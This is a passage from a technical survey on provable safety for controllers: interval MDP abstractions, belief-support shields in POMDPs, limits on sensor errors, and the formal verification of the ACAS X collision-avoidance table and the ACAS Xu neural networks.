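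Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) removed the equations altogether in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*. Their method needs only recorded transitions and a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast two nearby states can move apart. With a bound of 1.5, two states 0.2 apart will be at most 0.3 apart after one step with the same control input and the same wind. One recorded transition therefore limits where every other state in the cell could have gone under the same conditions. Because the method can no longer calculate how to steer all these states to the same point, the intervals must also cover the spread of outcomes within a cell.

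*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) turns this approach into a general software tool. The user supplies a Lipschitz bound and a simulator that can start from any chosen state. A wrong bound would invalidate the guarantee, and some systems have no such bound. The bouncing ball has none because two balls that start a step in almost the same state can end it moving in opposite directions, if one bounces just before the step ends and the other just after.

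Intervals also discard some information. If half of all outcomes land close to the border between two cells, the probability of each cell may be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, but the two always add up to about 0.5. Separate intervals allow both probabilities to be 0 at once. DARSY can reduce this loss by adding limits for whole blocks of cells. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) shows that, with interval MDPs, making the grid ever finer is not guaranteed in general to lead to the best possible controller. It proves that this guarantee does hold for an alternative model, which first assigns a probability to a group of cells and then assumes the worst cell within it.

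The number of state variables remains a severe limit. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, estimate the next value of each variable separately. If each of four variables has ten possible values, this takes 40 probabilities per state and action, instead of one for each of the 10,000 combinations. On systems with at most four variables, their method used up to 23 times less memory than an ordinary interval MDP and raised the guaranteed probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. It requires the disturbances to different variables to be independent. A gust that changes a drone's position and speed together would violate this, although a change of coordinates sometimes helps.

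Both methods from November 2026 still assume that the noise is independent over time and that the controller sees the full state. There has been some progress on relaxing the second assumption. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (2023) cites an extension to partly observable linear systems, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses intervals for vision-based systems.

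The drone and satellite controllers have run only in simulation, and there seems to be no published hardware test of a guarantee from an interval MDP. The simulations used the same equations as the proof, so they could not reveal an error in those equations. Testing a guarantee as modest as 0.75 on a real drone would be practical. If the true success rate were 0.85, about a hundred flights would usually be enough to show with 95% confidence that it exceeds 0.75.

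## Grid tasks in which the controller cannot see the full state

The drone in the last section always had its exact position and velocity. Many robots have less information, because an obstacle is out of view or two places look alike. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes such tasks by adding to an MDP a list of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The controller receives only the observations and has to infer the state from them and its past actions.

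### Beliefs and belief supports

Suppose a patrol robot moves along a corridor of cells numbered 1 to 7. At each step it moves left, stays or moves right, with probability 1/3 each, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. A delivery robot waits at a door beside cell 4 and has to cross the corridor there. It can see only cell 4, but it can use a step to run a scan that shows where the patrol robot is. The robots collide if they are in cell 4 at the same time.

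A belief is a probability for each state, given everything the controller has observed and done. The belief support is the set of states with a probability above zero.

| Step | Observation | Belief support | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patrol robot in cell 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | Cell 4 empty | 3, 5 | 1/2 each |
| 2 | Cell 4 empty | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1/4 each |
| 3 | Cell 4 empty | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 0.1 for cells 1 and 7, 0.2 for the others |
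| 4 | Scan shows cell 6 | 6 | 1 |

At each step, the controller first spreads the old belief b over the states that could come next. It then weights each of these by how well it fits the new observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here P is the probability of moving from state s to s′ under action a, Z is the probability of observing o in s′, and the sum runs over all states s. The controller then rescales the results to add up to 1. To update the support, it only needs to know which of these probabilities are above zero.

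Between steps 1 and 3, the patrol robot may be in cell 3 or 5 and could enter cell 4 at the next step, so crossing is never certain to be safe. One step after the scan, the patrol robot can only be in cell 5, 6 or 7, so the delivery robot can enter cell 4 safely and leave it on the following step.

### Computing a shield on supports

In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) look for policies that never enter a bad state and reach a goal with probability 1. They call a belief winning if such a policy exists. Whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, because any chance of entering a bad state violates the requirement. If the patrol robot stayed put 98% of the time and moved each way 1% of the time, the supports in the table and the safe crossings would be the same.

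This replaces infinitely many beliefs with a finite number of supports. The shield permits an action only if every possible next observation leads to a winning support. The bouncing ball's shield works the same way, but with cells instead of supports.

The number of supports can still grow exponentially with the number of states. One test grid has 37 states but about a billion supports. Junges and colleagues avoid listing them all by having a solver search for simple policies that choose an action from the current observation alone.

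A policy that chooses each action from the current observation alone is not always enough. In an example maze, three corridors lead down from a passage. The middle one ends at the goal and the outer two end in traps, but halfway down they all look the same to the robot. It must go up if it is in an outer corridor and down if it is in the middle one, so no single action works for this observation. The solver first finds a policy for the two top corners of the maze, then adds "follow that policy" as a new action. A robot that knows it is in one of the outer corridors can now go up one cell and take that action. Each round can add more winning supports. The solver may miss some, which makes the shield more restrictive but not unsafe.

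Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that, to avoid bad states, the shield's model must include every transition that can occur, while extra transitions only make the shield more cautious. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the formal definition is correct.) To guarantee that the goal also stays within reach, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can occur, because otherwise the robot might rely on a route that doesn't exist. Neither guarantee requires the designer to know the transition probabilities.

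The condition for avoiding bad states is the same one that made the bouncing ball's shield sound. A support shield could therefore remain sound for continuous motion if its grid included every transition and sensor reading the real system can produce.

### Results on six grids

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks from the earlier study. The sizes and computing times below come from Junges and colleagues.

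| Task | Unknown to the robot | Grid | States | Supports | Winning supports found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Which rocks are dangerous | 4 × 4 | 331 | 350,000 | 350,000 | 19 s |
| Refuel | Its exact position and fuel level | 6 × 6 | 270 | 560 trillion | 120 billion | 6 s |
| Evade | Where a faster pursuer is, when out of view | 6 × 6 | 4,232 | 110 million | 100 million | 142 s |
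| Avoid | Where patrolling robots are, when out of view | 6 × 6 | 5,976 | 1,100 trillion | 1,100 trillion | 167 s |
| Intercept | Where the robot it must catch is, when out of view | 7 × 7 | 4,705 | 64 billion | 92,000 | 116 s |
| Obstacle | Its own position | 6 × 6 | 37 | 1.1 billion | 41 million | 2 s |

The method also handled a second version of each task. All 12 calculations finished within 15 minutes on one core of a laptop, whereas ordinary model checking of the supports finished only three.

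Carr and colleagues then trained a neural network on each task for 5,000 episodes. The next table gives the average number of episodes with a safety violation for one learning algorithm.

| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Suddenly switched off after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradually phased out | 27 | 5 |

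The zeros follow from the theorem, because the simulated tasks had exactly the transitions that the shield assumed. They confirm that the program works, but don't show that it would work with an inaccurate model.

The shield's effect on learning is more informative. In Obstacle, a robot that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, but with the shield it reached the goal after about 47. Giving the network the belief support without a shield helped it learn but did not prevent violations. The network whose shield was phased out had learned most of the safe behaviour, although its safety was no longer guaranteed.

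In Evade, the shield made little difference to the learner's performance. About nine in ten supports are winning, and the moves the shield blocks would rarely have led to a collision. In one run, the shield blocked two directions of travel, and the robot scanned the grid instead, which shrank the support. In Refuel, the shield hurt performance when episodes were very short. The unshielded robot risked running out of fuel and often reached the goal, while the shielded one went back to recharge and ran out of time.

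### Questions that no algorithm can answer

A support shield deals only with certainty. A designer might prefer to require a success probability of at least 0.99, but that is a much harder problem. The table covers only tasks without a time limit and combines results from *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009), *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) and *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015).

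| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a policy can reach the goal with at least a given probability | Undecidable, even approximately |
| Find the policy with the highest total reward, when later rewards count for less | Undecidable |
| Decide whether a policy can reach the goal with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete |
| Decide whether a policy can stay safe forever with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete |
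| Decide whether a policy can, with probability 1, eventually stop entering certain states | Undecidable in general, exponential for policies with finite memory |
| Decide whether a policy without memory can reach the goal with probability 1 | NP-complete |

"Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer for every POMDP. For an EXPTIME-complete problem, such a program exists, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the POMDP. NP-complete problems are also hard in the worst case, but modern solvers handle many large examples, which is why Junges and colleagues search for simple policies.

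These results concern finding a policy, and checking a given policy can be much easier. A trained controller with finite memory turns the POMDP into a Markov chain, where each state combines a task state with a memory state. If the chain is small enough, a tool such as Storm can calculate the controller's failure probability.

### Sensors with unlimited errors

In the corridor, finding cell 4 empty rules out one position with certainty. Physical sensors rarely provide that certainty. Engineers often model sensor errors with a normal distribution, which treats no error as impossible, however large.

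Suppose the delivery robot's view and scan were replaced by a distance sensor with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and each cell were one metre long. A two-metre error would be 20 standard deviations, with a probability below 1 in 10⁸⁸. Because that probability is above zero, no reading excludes any cell. Starting from cell 4, the support grows to all seven cells in three steps and never shrinks, so the shield never lets the robot cross, despite the sensor's accuracy.

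When every observation is possible in every state, the support depends only on the robot's own actions, so the shield permits only what a robot without sensors could do safely. This may still be useful in some tasks, since driving into a corner until the robot can go no further establishes its position, but it is little help against a moving obstacle.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested the support shield with unreliable perception on aircraft taxiing (covered in a later section), balancing a pole on a cart, and modified versions of Obstacle and Refuel with artificial sensor errors.

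| Task | States | Observations | Result with the support shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 16 | 16 | No winning support |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | No permitted action at some point in 98–99% of runs |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | Too many supports to compute |
| Pole on a cart | 82 | 82 | About 97–99% of runs completed safely |

The taxiing result is the closest to the argument about unlimited errors. The perception system confuses so many states that every support the aircraft can reach contains states that require conflicting actions. In Obstacle, the problem is that three observations cannot distinguish 50 states well, even without errors. The shield works for the pole because each observation almost identifies the state.

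The pole model has 82 states because it divides each of four continuous variables into only three ranges and adds a failure state. Scarbro and Mangal state that their guarantees apply to the finite models, and they leave extending them to continuous motion to other methods.

### Limiting the errors or accepting some risk

One solution is to treat errors above a certain size as impossible. If the sensor in the corridor is never wrong by more than one cell, a reading of 7 leaves only cells 6 and 7 possible, and the robot can cross. A reading of 6 leaves cell 5 possible as well, so the robot has to wait.

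The guarantee fails whenever an error exceeds the limit. With normally distributed errors and a limit of five standard deviations, this happens about once in 1.7 million readings. At ten readings per second, the chance of at least one such error in an hour is about 2%. Reflections and similar faults may make large errors more common in real sensors than a normal distribution predicts.

A designer can instead keep the probabilities and accept some risk. At step 3 in the corridor, the chance of a collision during a crossing is (0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.13. Scarbro and Mangal propose a shield that starts from the actions that would be permitted if the robot could see everything. It allows an action only if the probability that it is permitted in the true state is at least β. At step 3, crossing is certain to be safe from cells 1, 2, 6 and 7, which have a total probability of 0.6, so the shield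 allows crossing only if β is 0.6 or less.

They estimate the observation probabilities from labelled data and give each one an interval, much like the drone's wind probabilities. The controller then has a range of beliefs. In their worked example, the belief in a state starts between 0.4 and 0.6. The observation that arrives has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in that state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the only other one. The lowest possible new belief is

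(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. An action that is safe only in the first state therefore counts as 54% likely to be safe, and a shield with β = 0.6 blocks it.

If the intervals are correct, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least (βγ)^H, where γ is the lowest probability that a permitted action keeps the system safe. In Obstacle, γ is 1, so with β = 0.95 the lower bound for 25 steps is only 0.28. In simulation, 94% of runs avoided a crash, but 81% got stuck with no permitted action. For the bound to reach 99% over an hour with ten decisions per second, β would have to be about 0.9999997.

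The bound is so low partly because it counts every action that might be unsafe as a failure. In the corridor, for example, crossing with the patrol robot in the next cell leads to a collision only one time in three. The calculation was also too slow to be practical for Refuel and the pole, and a faster version based on sampling has no guarantee.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that doesn't need a model of the sensor. The perception system returns a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield permits only actions that are safe in all of them. The guarantee covers single decisions and assumes that the situations the system meets resemble those in its calibration data. That assumption may not hold, because the shield itself changes where the system goes.

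Other recent methods work with continuous states or camera images. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) can act on a system with infinitely many states and unknown transition probabilities, but it always receives the correct cell. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) uses a trained classifier to update beliefs from images, as part of a planning method rather than a shield.

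*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) comes closest to a shield for noisy continuous sensors. Before each action, its program predicts whether a simple backup controller could still return the system to a known safe region within a set number of steps. If the probability of return is too low, the backup takes over. The permitted failure probabilities add up over time, so a 1% limit over 1,000 steps allows 1 in 100,000 per step.

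This method needs no grid, but its proof assumes that the backup controller keeps the system inside the safe region for every possible sequence of sensor errors. The backup's correction is proportional to the measured deviation, so a large enough error would usually push the system out of that region. Normally distributed errors can be arbitrarily large, so the assumption can hold only if something, such as a limit on the motors' force, restricts their effect.

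### A proof of transfer for linear systems

Unlimited sensor errors do not rule out every kind of guarantee. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, prove a bound on the sim-to-real gap for systems of the form

x(h+1) = A·x(h) + B·u(h) + w(h)

y(h) = C·x(h) + z(h)

where x is the true state, u is the control input, y is the sensor reading, and w and z are independent, normally distributed noise. In such a system the belief is also a normal distribution, so a standard method called the Kalman filter can update it with a few matrix operations. No grid is necessary.

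The designer doesn't know the matrices A, B and C, but has a set of simulators, one of which matches the real system exactly. A policy's cost is the expected sum of squared sensor readings and control inputs. Its gap in a simulator is how far its cost there exceeds the lowest that any policy could achieve. Training selects the policy whose largest gap across the simulators is smallest.

For a task of H steps, the theorem bounds this policy's gap on the real system at the order of √(δH), where δ measures the complexity of the set of simulators. Making the task 100 times as long raises this bound only about tenfold, so the bound on the loss per step falls to about a tenth. Hu and colleagues also prove that no training method can guarantee a gap that grows more slowly than √H for every set of simulators.

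The policy can achieve this because it remembers past readings, and these gradually reveal which simulator matches the real system. The proof constructs a learning algorithm that identifies the system while controlling it, then shows that the trained policy cannot do much worse than this algorithm. The influence of old readings decays exponentially, so a short history is enough.

The assumptions are restrictive. The system must be linear, and one simulator must match it perfectly. The control inputs must be able to influence every part of the state, and the readings must eventually reveal the full state. The real system must settle down without any control. This excludes an ordinary vehicle whose state includes its position, because it does not drift back by itself after a gust pushes it aside. Hu and colleagues leave nonlinear systems as an open question.

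The theorem also concerns expected cost, not safety. A policy can have a low average cost and still occasionally hit an obstacle. With normally distributed disturbances, the state will eventually leave any bounded region, and the theorem sets no limit on how soon this may happen.

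## ACAS X: a collision-avoidance table checked against continuous flight

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used a grid model to design ACAS X, the next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System for airliners. ACAS X warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and tells them how to change their climb or descent. Its advice comes from an MDP solved in advance on a grid. The grid is a numerical approximation of flight, not a sound abstraction, so solving the MDP does not prove that the advice is safe in continuous motion. With FAA funding, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins compared the advice with proofs about continuous flight.

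### From an MDP to a table of scores

Airliners already carry an older system called TCAS, which the US Congress made mandatory after midair collisions in 1978 and 1986. TCAS uses fixed rules to decide whether there is a hazard, whether to climb or descend, and how fast, according to the aviation news site The Air Current.

ACAS X replaces these rules with optimisation. Its MDP contains the probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, has a large negative score. Issuing an advisory has a small negative score, because unnecessary alarms disturb pilots. Dynamic programming then gives every action a in every state s a total score:

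Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate score, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose a near collision scores −1 and an advisory scores −0.01. The best policy then issues an advisory only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. If a later advisory would work equally well, the policy delays the advisory, since the conflict may resolve without one.

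*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes the grid for version 13 of the table (run 13).

| Variable | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | 45 |
| Own climb rate | 25 |
| Other aircraft's climb rate | 25 |
| Previous advisory, and whether the pilot is following it | 33 |
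| Horizontal distance | 101 |
| Relative horizontal speed | 187 |
| Angle of approach | 37 |

Multiplying these numbers gives 648,591,384,375 grid points. The points are closer together where small differences matter more. Relative heights, for example, are 50 feet apart near zero and 4,000 feet apart at the edge of the grid.

ACAS X obtains its scores for these points by combining two much smaller tables. A timing table with 698,819 points covers the three horizontal variables, and a second table with about 38 million points supplies the scores for the advisories. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest grid points, corrects for factors such as the ground or coordination with another equipped aircraft, and selects the advisory with the highest score. It can issue a new advisory every second.

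### Proving when an advisory is safe

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou model-checked an MDP based on the ACAS X design, but Jeannin and colleagues point out that this analysis inherited the grid's errors. Jeannin and colleagues instead started from equations for continuous flight and worked out when each advisory is safe, without using the table.

The model uses differential dynamic logic, which can express both discrete decisions and motion that follows differential equations. The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the proofs. Both aircraft fly straight at constant horizontal speed, and the one not receiving the advisory also keeps a constant climb rate. The pilot receiving the advisory reacts within a set delay and then changes the climb rate with at least a set acceleration. For most advisories, the ACAS X designers assume a delay of up to five seconds and an acceleration of at least a quarter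 of gravity (g/4).

A pilot told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more can comply in infinitely many ways, but the slowest permitted response gives the lowest flight path. Let v be the current climb rate, u the advised rate and a the minimum acceleration. If the pilot reacts at once and v is below u, the height gained on the lowest path after t seconds is

H(t) = v·t + a·t²/2 until the aircraft reaches rate u

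H(t) = u·t − (u − v)²/(2a) afterwards

The advisory is safe if, at every moment, the other aircraft is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this path. Any faster climb only increases the separation. The same argument applies to advisories to descend, with up and down reversed.

This condition refers to every future moment, and a program cannot check those one by one. The researchers therefore derived inequalities that use only the current positions and speeds, and proved them equivalent to the original condition. A program can then check an advisory with a little arithmetic, and the result covers every continuous path in the model, including motion between the system's decisions.

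The extended study by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, distinguishes two conditions:

- An advisory is *safe* if a pilot who follows it indefinitely, in any permitted way, never has a near collision.
- An advisory is *safeable* if the pilot can follow it for a limited time and the system can still prevent a near collision with a second advisory.

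In this study, a *counterexample* is a grid point where the table's advisory fails the chosen condition but another available advisory meets it. This is weaker than the usual meaning of the word, since a near collision need not follow. If no advisory meets the condition, as when two aircraft are already about to collide head-on, the point is "unresolvable" and does not count as a counterexample.

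### Checking 648 billion points

The researchers took about eight days to compare the table with the safe regions on a cluster of ten 48-core computers. In the 2015 results, 15.2 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples to the "safe" condition if the pilot reacted after three seconds, and 15.6 billion (2.4%) if the pilot reacted at once. The other 97.7% in the three-second case includes the unresolvable points, so it is not a safety rate.

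The percentage also depends on which points are included. The 2016 study limited the "safe" check to about 196 billion points where no advisory was already in force. It again found about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of those points.

Many of these counterexamples were harmless. When the researchers turned counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, ACAS X often resolved them with a later advisory. They therefore introduced the "safeable" condition, which produced far fewer counterexamples. The table gives the number of counterexamples, in millions, for two of the four acceleration limits they tested. Each limit applies until the pilot starts following an advisory.

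| Pilot's acceleration before complying | Responds after 0 s, then 1 s | 1 s, then 2 s | 3 s, then 5 s | 5 s, then 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 266 | 100 | 39 | 32 |
| Up to g/2 in either direction | 399 | 164 | 669 | 899 |

The two times are when the pilot starts to follow the first and second advisories. The largest number is only 0.14% of all grid points.

In the first row, slower pilots produce fewer counterexamples, but this doesn't mean slow reactions are safer. Jeannin and colleagues believe many points become unresolvable when the pilot reacts later, so they no longer count as counterexamples. The number of unresolvable points in that row rises from 11.0 billion to 11.6 billion.

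### One encounter in numbers

In one counterexample from the 2016 study, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approaching head-on at 200 feet per second. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 33 feet per second. The other is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second.

If neither pilot changes anything, the aircraft pass each other after 20 seconds. By then the first has climbed 660 feet and the second is 100 feet above the first aircraft's starting height, so they are 560 feet apart vertically.

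The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once with an acceleration of g/4 levels off after about four seconds, having gained 68 feet. When the aircraft pass, their vertical separation is 32 feet. About a second later they are at the same height and 260 feet apart. The advisory causes a near collision unless the system changes it in time. An advisory to maintain the climb would have been safe.

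The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulations and was correcting it in a later version. The 2015 paper describes a similar encounter. The developers traced it mainly to inaccurate horizontal timing in the table and were improving the timing estimates.

The "safeable" counterexamples are more worrying because a second advisory may come too late. In one, both aircraft are descending, and the other aircraft is 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table's advisory is "maintain descent". If the pilot can respond to a second advisory only after seven seconds, neither the steepest available descent nor a climb prevents a near collision. An immediate advisory to climb would have prevented it. Jeannin and colleagues turned such cases into short test encounters for the designers.

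They also discussed three ways of building the safe regions into ACAS X. The designers could penalise advisories outside these regions when they solve the MDP, add a similar penalty to the scores in flight, or replace an unsafe advisory just before it reaches the pilot. The last option would work much like a shield. It offers the strongest guarantee if flight follows the model, but adds a component to the system.

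### What the comparison leaves open

The comparison does not cover the space between grid points, so Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. It leaves some of the table's decisions unchecked, whereas the bouncing ball's sampled shields left some of the motion unchecked.

Interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring grid point. Suppose "climb", "descend" and "do not climb" score 10, 0 and 6 at one point and 0, 10 and 6 at the next. Halfway between them, the scores are 5, 5 and 6, so the system selects "do not climb". If that advisory is unsafe there, checking the two grid points will not reveal the danger.

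If the same advisory has the highest score at every corner of a cell, it does so throughout the cell. For cells where the highest-scoring advisory differs between corners, Jeannin and colleagues proposed flagging any cell that contains both a point where an advisory is unsafe and a point where the system selects it. These may be different points, so the method can flag a safe cell, but any cell it does not flag is safe in the model. In 2016 they still listed guarantees for interpolated advisories as future work.

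The comparison also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, but the real system estimates them from imperfect sensors. It assumes that neither aircraft turns and that the intruding aircraft keeps a constant climb rate. It leaves out encounters with several aircraft and the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight. A grid point that passes is therefore known to be safe only under these conditions.

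A grid point that fails is not necessarily dangerous, because some of the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. They also account for unlikely behaviour, such as a pilot who accelerates hard in the wrong direction before complying. The counts apply only to run 13, an interim version. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the standards bodies did not finalise the technical standard until September 2018. The safe regions do not depend on the table, so researchers can use them to check later versions.

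### Average risk and worst cases

The developers judge ACAS X by how much it reduces risk over a large set of realistic encounters, some based on recorded flights. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023), lists a better "risk ratio" and fewer alerts among the system's advantages over TCAS. The risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

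Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision without a collision-avoidance system. With the system, 100 of these still do, and so do 10 encounters that would otherwise have been harmless. The risk ratio is 110/1,000, or 0.11. That is a large improvement, but the system would fail a worst-case analysis because it caused 10 near collisions.

There are good reasons to prefer the average when deciding whether to install such a system. No system can prevent every near collision, and rejecting this one would leave 890 more. The number of grid points with counterexamples is also a poor guide to how often failures would occur in flight. One counterexample in the 2015 paper starts with an aircraft climbing at 10,000 feet per minute, and it counts as much as one with an ordinary climb.

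Pilots' behaviour strengthens the developers' case. The proofs assume that pilots follow every advisory, but The Air Current reports FAA figures showing that only 65% comply with TCAS advisories to climb and 70% with those to descend. If an advisory always worked when followed, 65% compliance would leave 35% of the risk, and 80% compliance would leave 20%. The Air Current also reports that ACAS X reduces nuisance alerts by 65% and collision risk by 20%, and that studies link fewer nuisance alerts to better compliance. A table that warned pilots whenever the worst case required it might therefore be less safe in practice, because the extra nuisance alerts could lower compliance.

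The average depends on how well the simulated encounters represent real traffic. A fault in a rare situation may hardly affect the risk ratio, even if the developers could easily correct it. The exhaustive comparison finds such faults better because it does not depend on how often a situation occurs. It was most useful to the developers as a source of difficult test cases, while the risk ratio was the better measure of the system's overall benefit.

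### When the other pilot manoeuvres

The assumption that the other aircraft flies straight is a serious limitation, since its pilot may also be trying to avoid a collision. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) treat the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They prove that, after a safe advisory, the first pilot has a strategy that avoids a near collision whatever the other does within set limits.

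In the simplest case with vertical manoeuvres, the other aircraft can accelerate up or down at up to c. The first pilot responds with an acceleration of a + c instead of a, so the acceleration relative to the other aircraft is still at least a and the earlier safe regions still apply. With a = g/4 and c = g/8, the pilot needs an acceleration of 3g/8.

This guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it shows only that at least one way of following an advisory succeeds, whereas the original theorem covers every permitted way. A pilot who responds with the usual g/4 acceleration may not be safe against an aircraft that accelerates in the same direction.

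ACAS X also does not measure the other aircraft's acceleration, so the strategy must always allow for the worst case. In the version of the proof without a time limit, Cleaveland and colleagues have the pilot keep accelerating at c even after reaching the advised rate. At g/8, this would add about 4,800 feet per minute to the climb rate in 20 seconds. The model limits acceleration but not climb rate, so a long encounter could require a higher climb rate than an airliner can reach.

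A separate proof covers the case where the other aircraft changes its horizontal closing speed within limits. Cleaveland and colleagues also extended the "safeable" condition to vertical manoeuvres, but left horizontal ones for future work. They did not repeat the comparison with the table.

### Approved but not yet in service

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to be operational around 2020. The FAA approved a standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in 2020, but by September 2023 no manufacturer had applied for certification under it. According to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026), Europe has also approved the system, but no airline was using it by June 2026. The manufacturer ACSS told AIN that it expected ACAS Xa to enter service between 2035 and 2040, because current rules require it only for entirely new aircraft types. Other versions are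 for helicopters and uncrewed aircraft, including ACAS Xu, whose neural networks are covered in the next section.

Interest in the system grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS gave a general traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction to climb or descend, because it suppresses such instructions near the ground. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) reports National Transportation Safety Board simulations in which ACAS Xa gave the warning eight seconds earlier. But ACAS Xa currently suppresses instructions at the same heights as TCAS, so even a perfect table of advisories would not have told the pilots how to manoeuvre. When the investigators lowered the height limit for instructions to 300 feet above the ground in the simulation,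 the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

The NTSB has recommended requiring ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, reports a December 2026 agreement to require ADS-B In by the end of 2031. ACAS X needs this equipment to receive the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Until airlines use ACAS Xa, nobody can compare its predicted 20% reduction in collision risk with results in service.

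## ACAS Xu: neural networks that pass their tests and still allow collisions

ACAS Xu is the drone version of ACAS X, and it commands turns instead of climbs and descents. Like the airliner version, it began as a table of scores computed from an MDP. The table took up more than 2 GB, which raised concerns that it might not fit in the limited memory of certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce the scores.

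These networks became one of the most popular test cases for neural network verification. Most published proofs about them are open-loop, meaning each covers one decision at a time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters and found that the networks sometimes allow collisions and can even cause them.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

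An advisory depends on seven variables: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers chose nine values for the time and paired each with the five possible previous advisories, giving 45 pairs. Each pair has its own network, which takes the other five variables as inputs.

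The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which orders no turn, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, so all 45 fit into less than 3 MB.

### What the first proofs covered

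*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made the networks a benchmark and introduced a verifier of the same name. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive ("on") or zero if it is not ("off"). Once each neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input in a given range violates a property. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, far too many to try.

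Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of neuron settings by calculating limits on each neuron's sum. For example, a network might add the outputs of two neurons, one receiving x and the other −x. If x lies between 0 and 1, the first neuron never receives a negative sum and the second never receives a positive one. The output is therefore x, and Reluplex doesn't need to try different settings. On the ACAS Xu networks, fixing about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the rest.

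Katz and colleagues tested ten properties.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no result for 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3. For an approaching intruder directly ahead, the network does not select "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
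| 4. The same for a slower intruder directly ahead that is flying away | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The network selects the expected advisory in one particular region | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the network never selects a strong turn | 1 | No result |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", it selects "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

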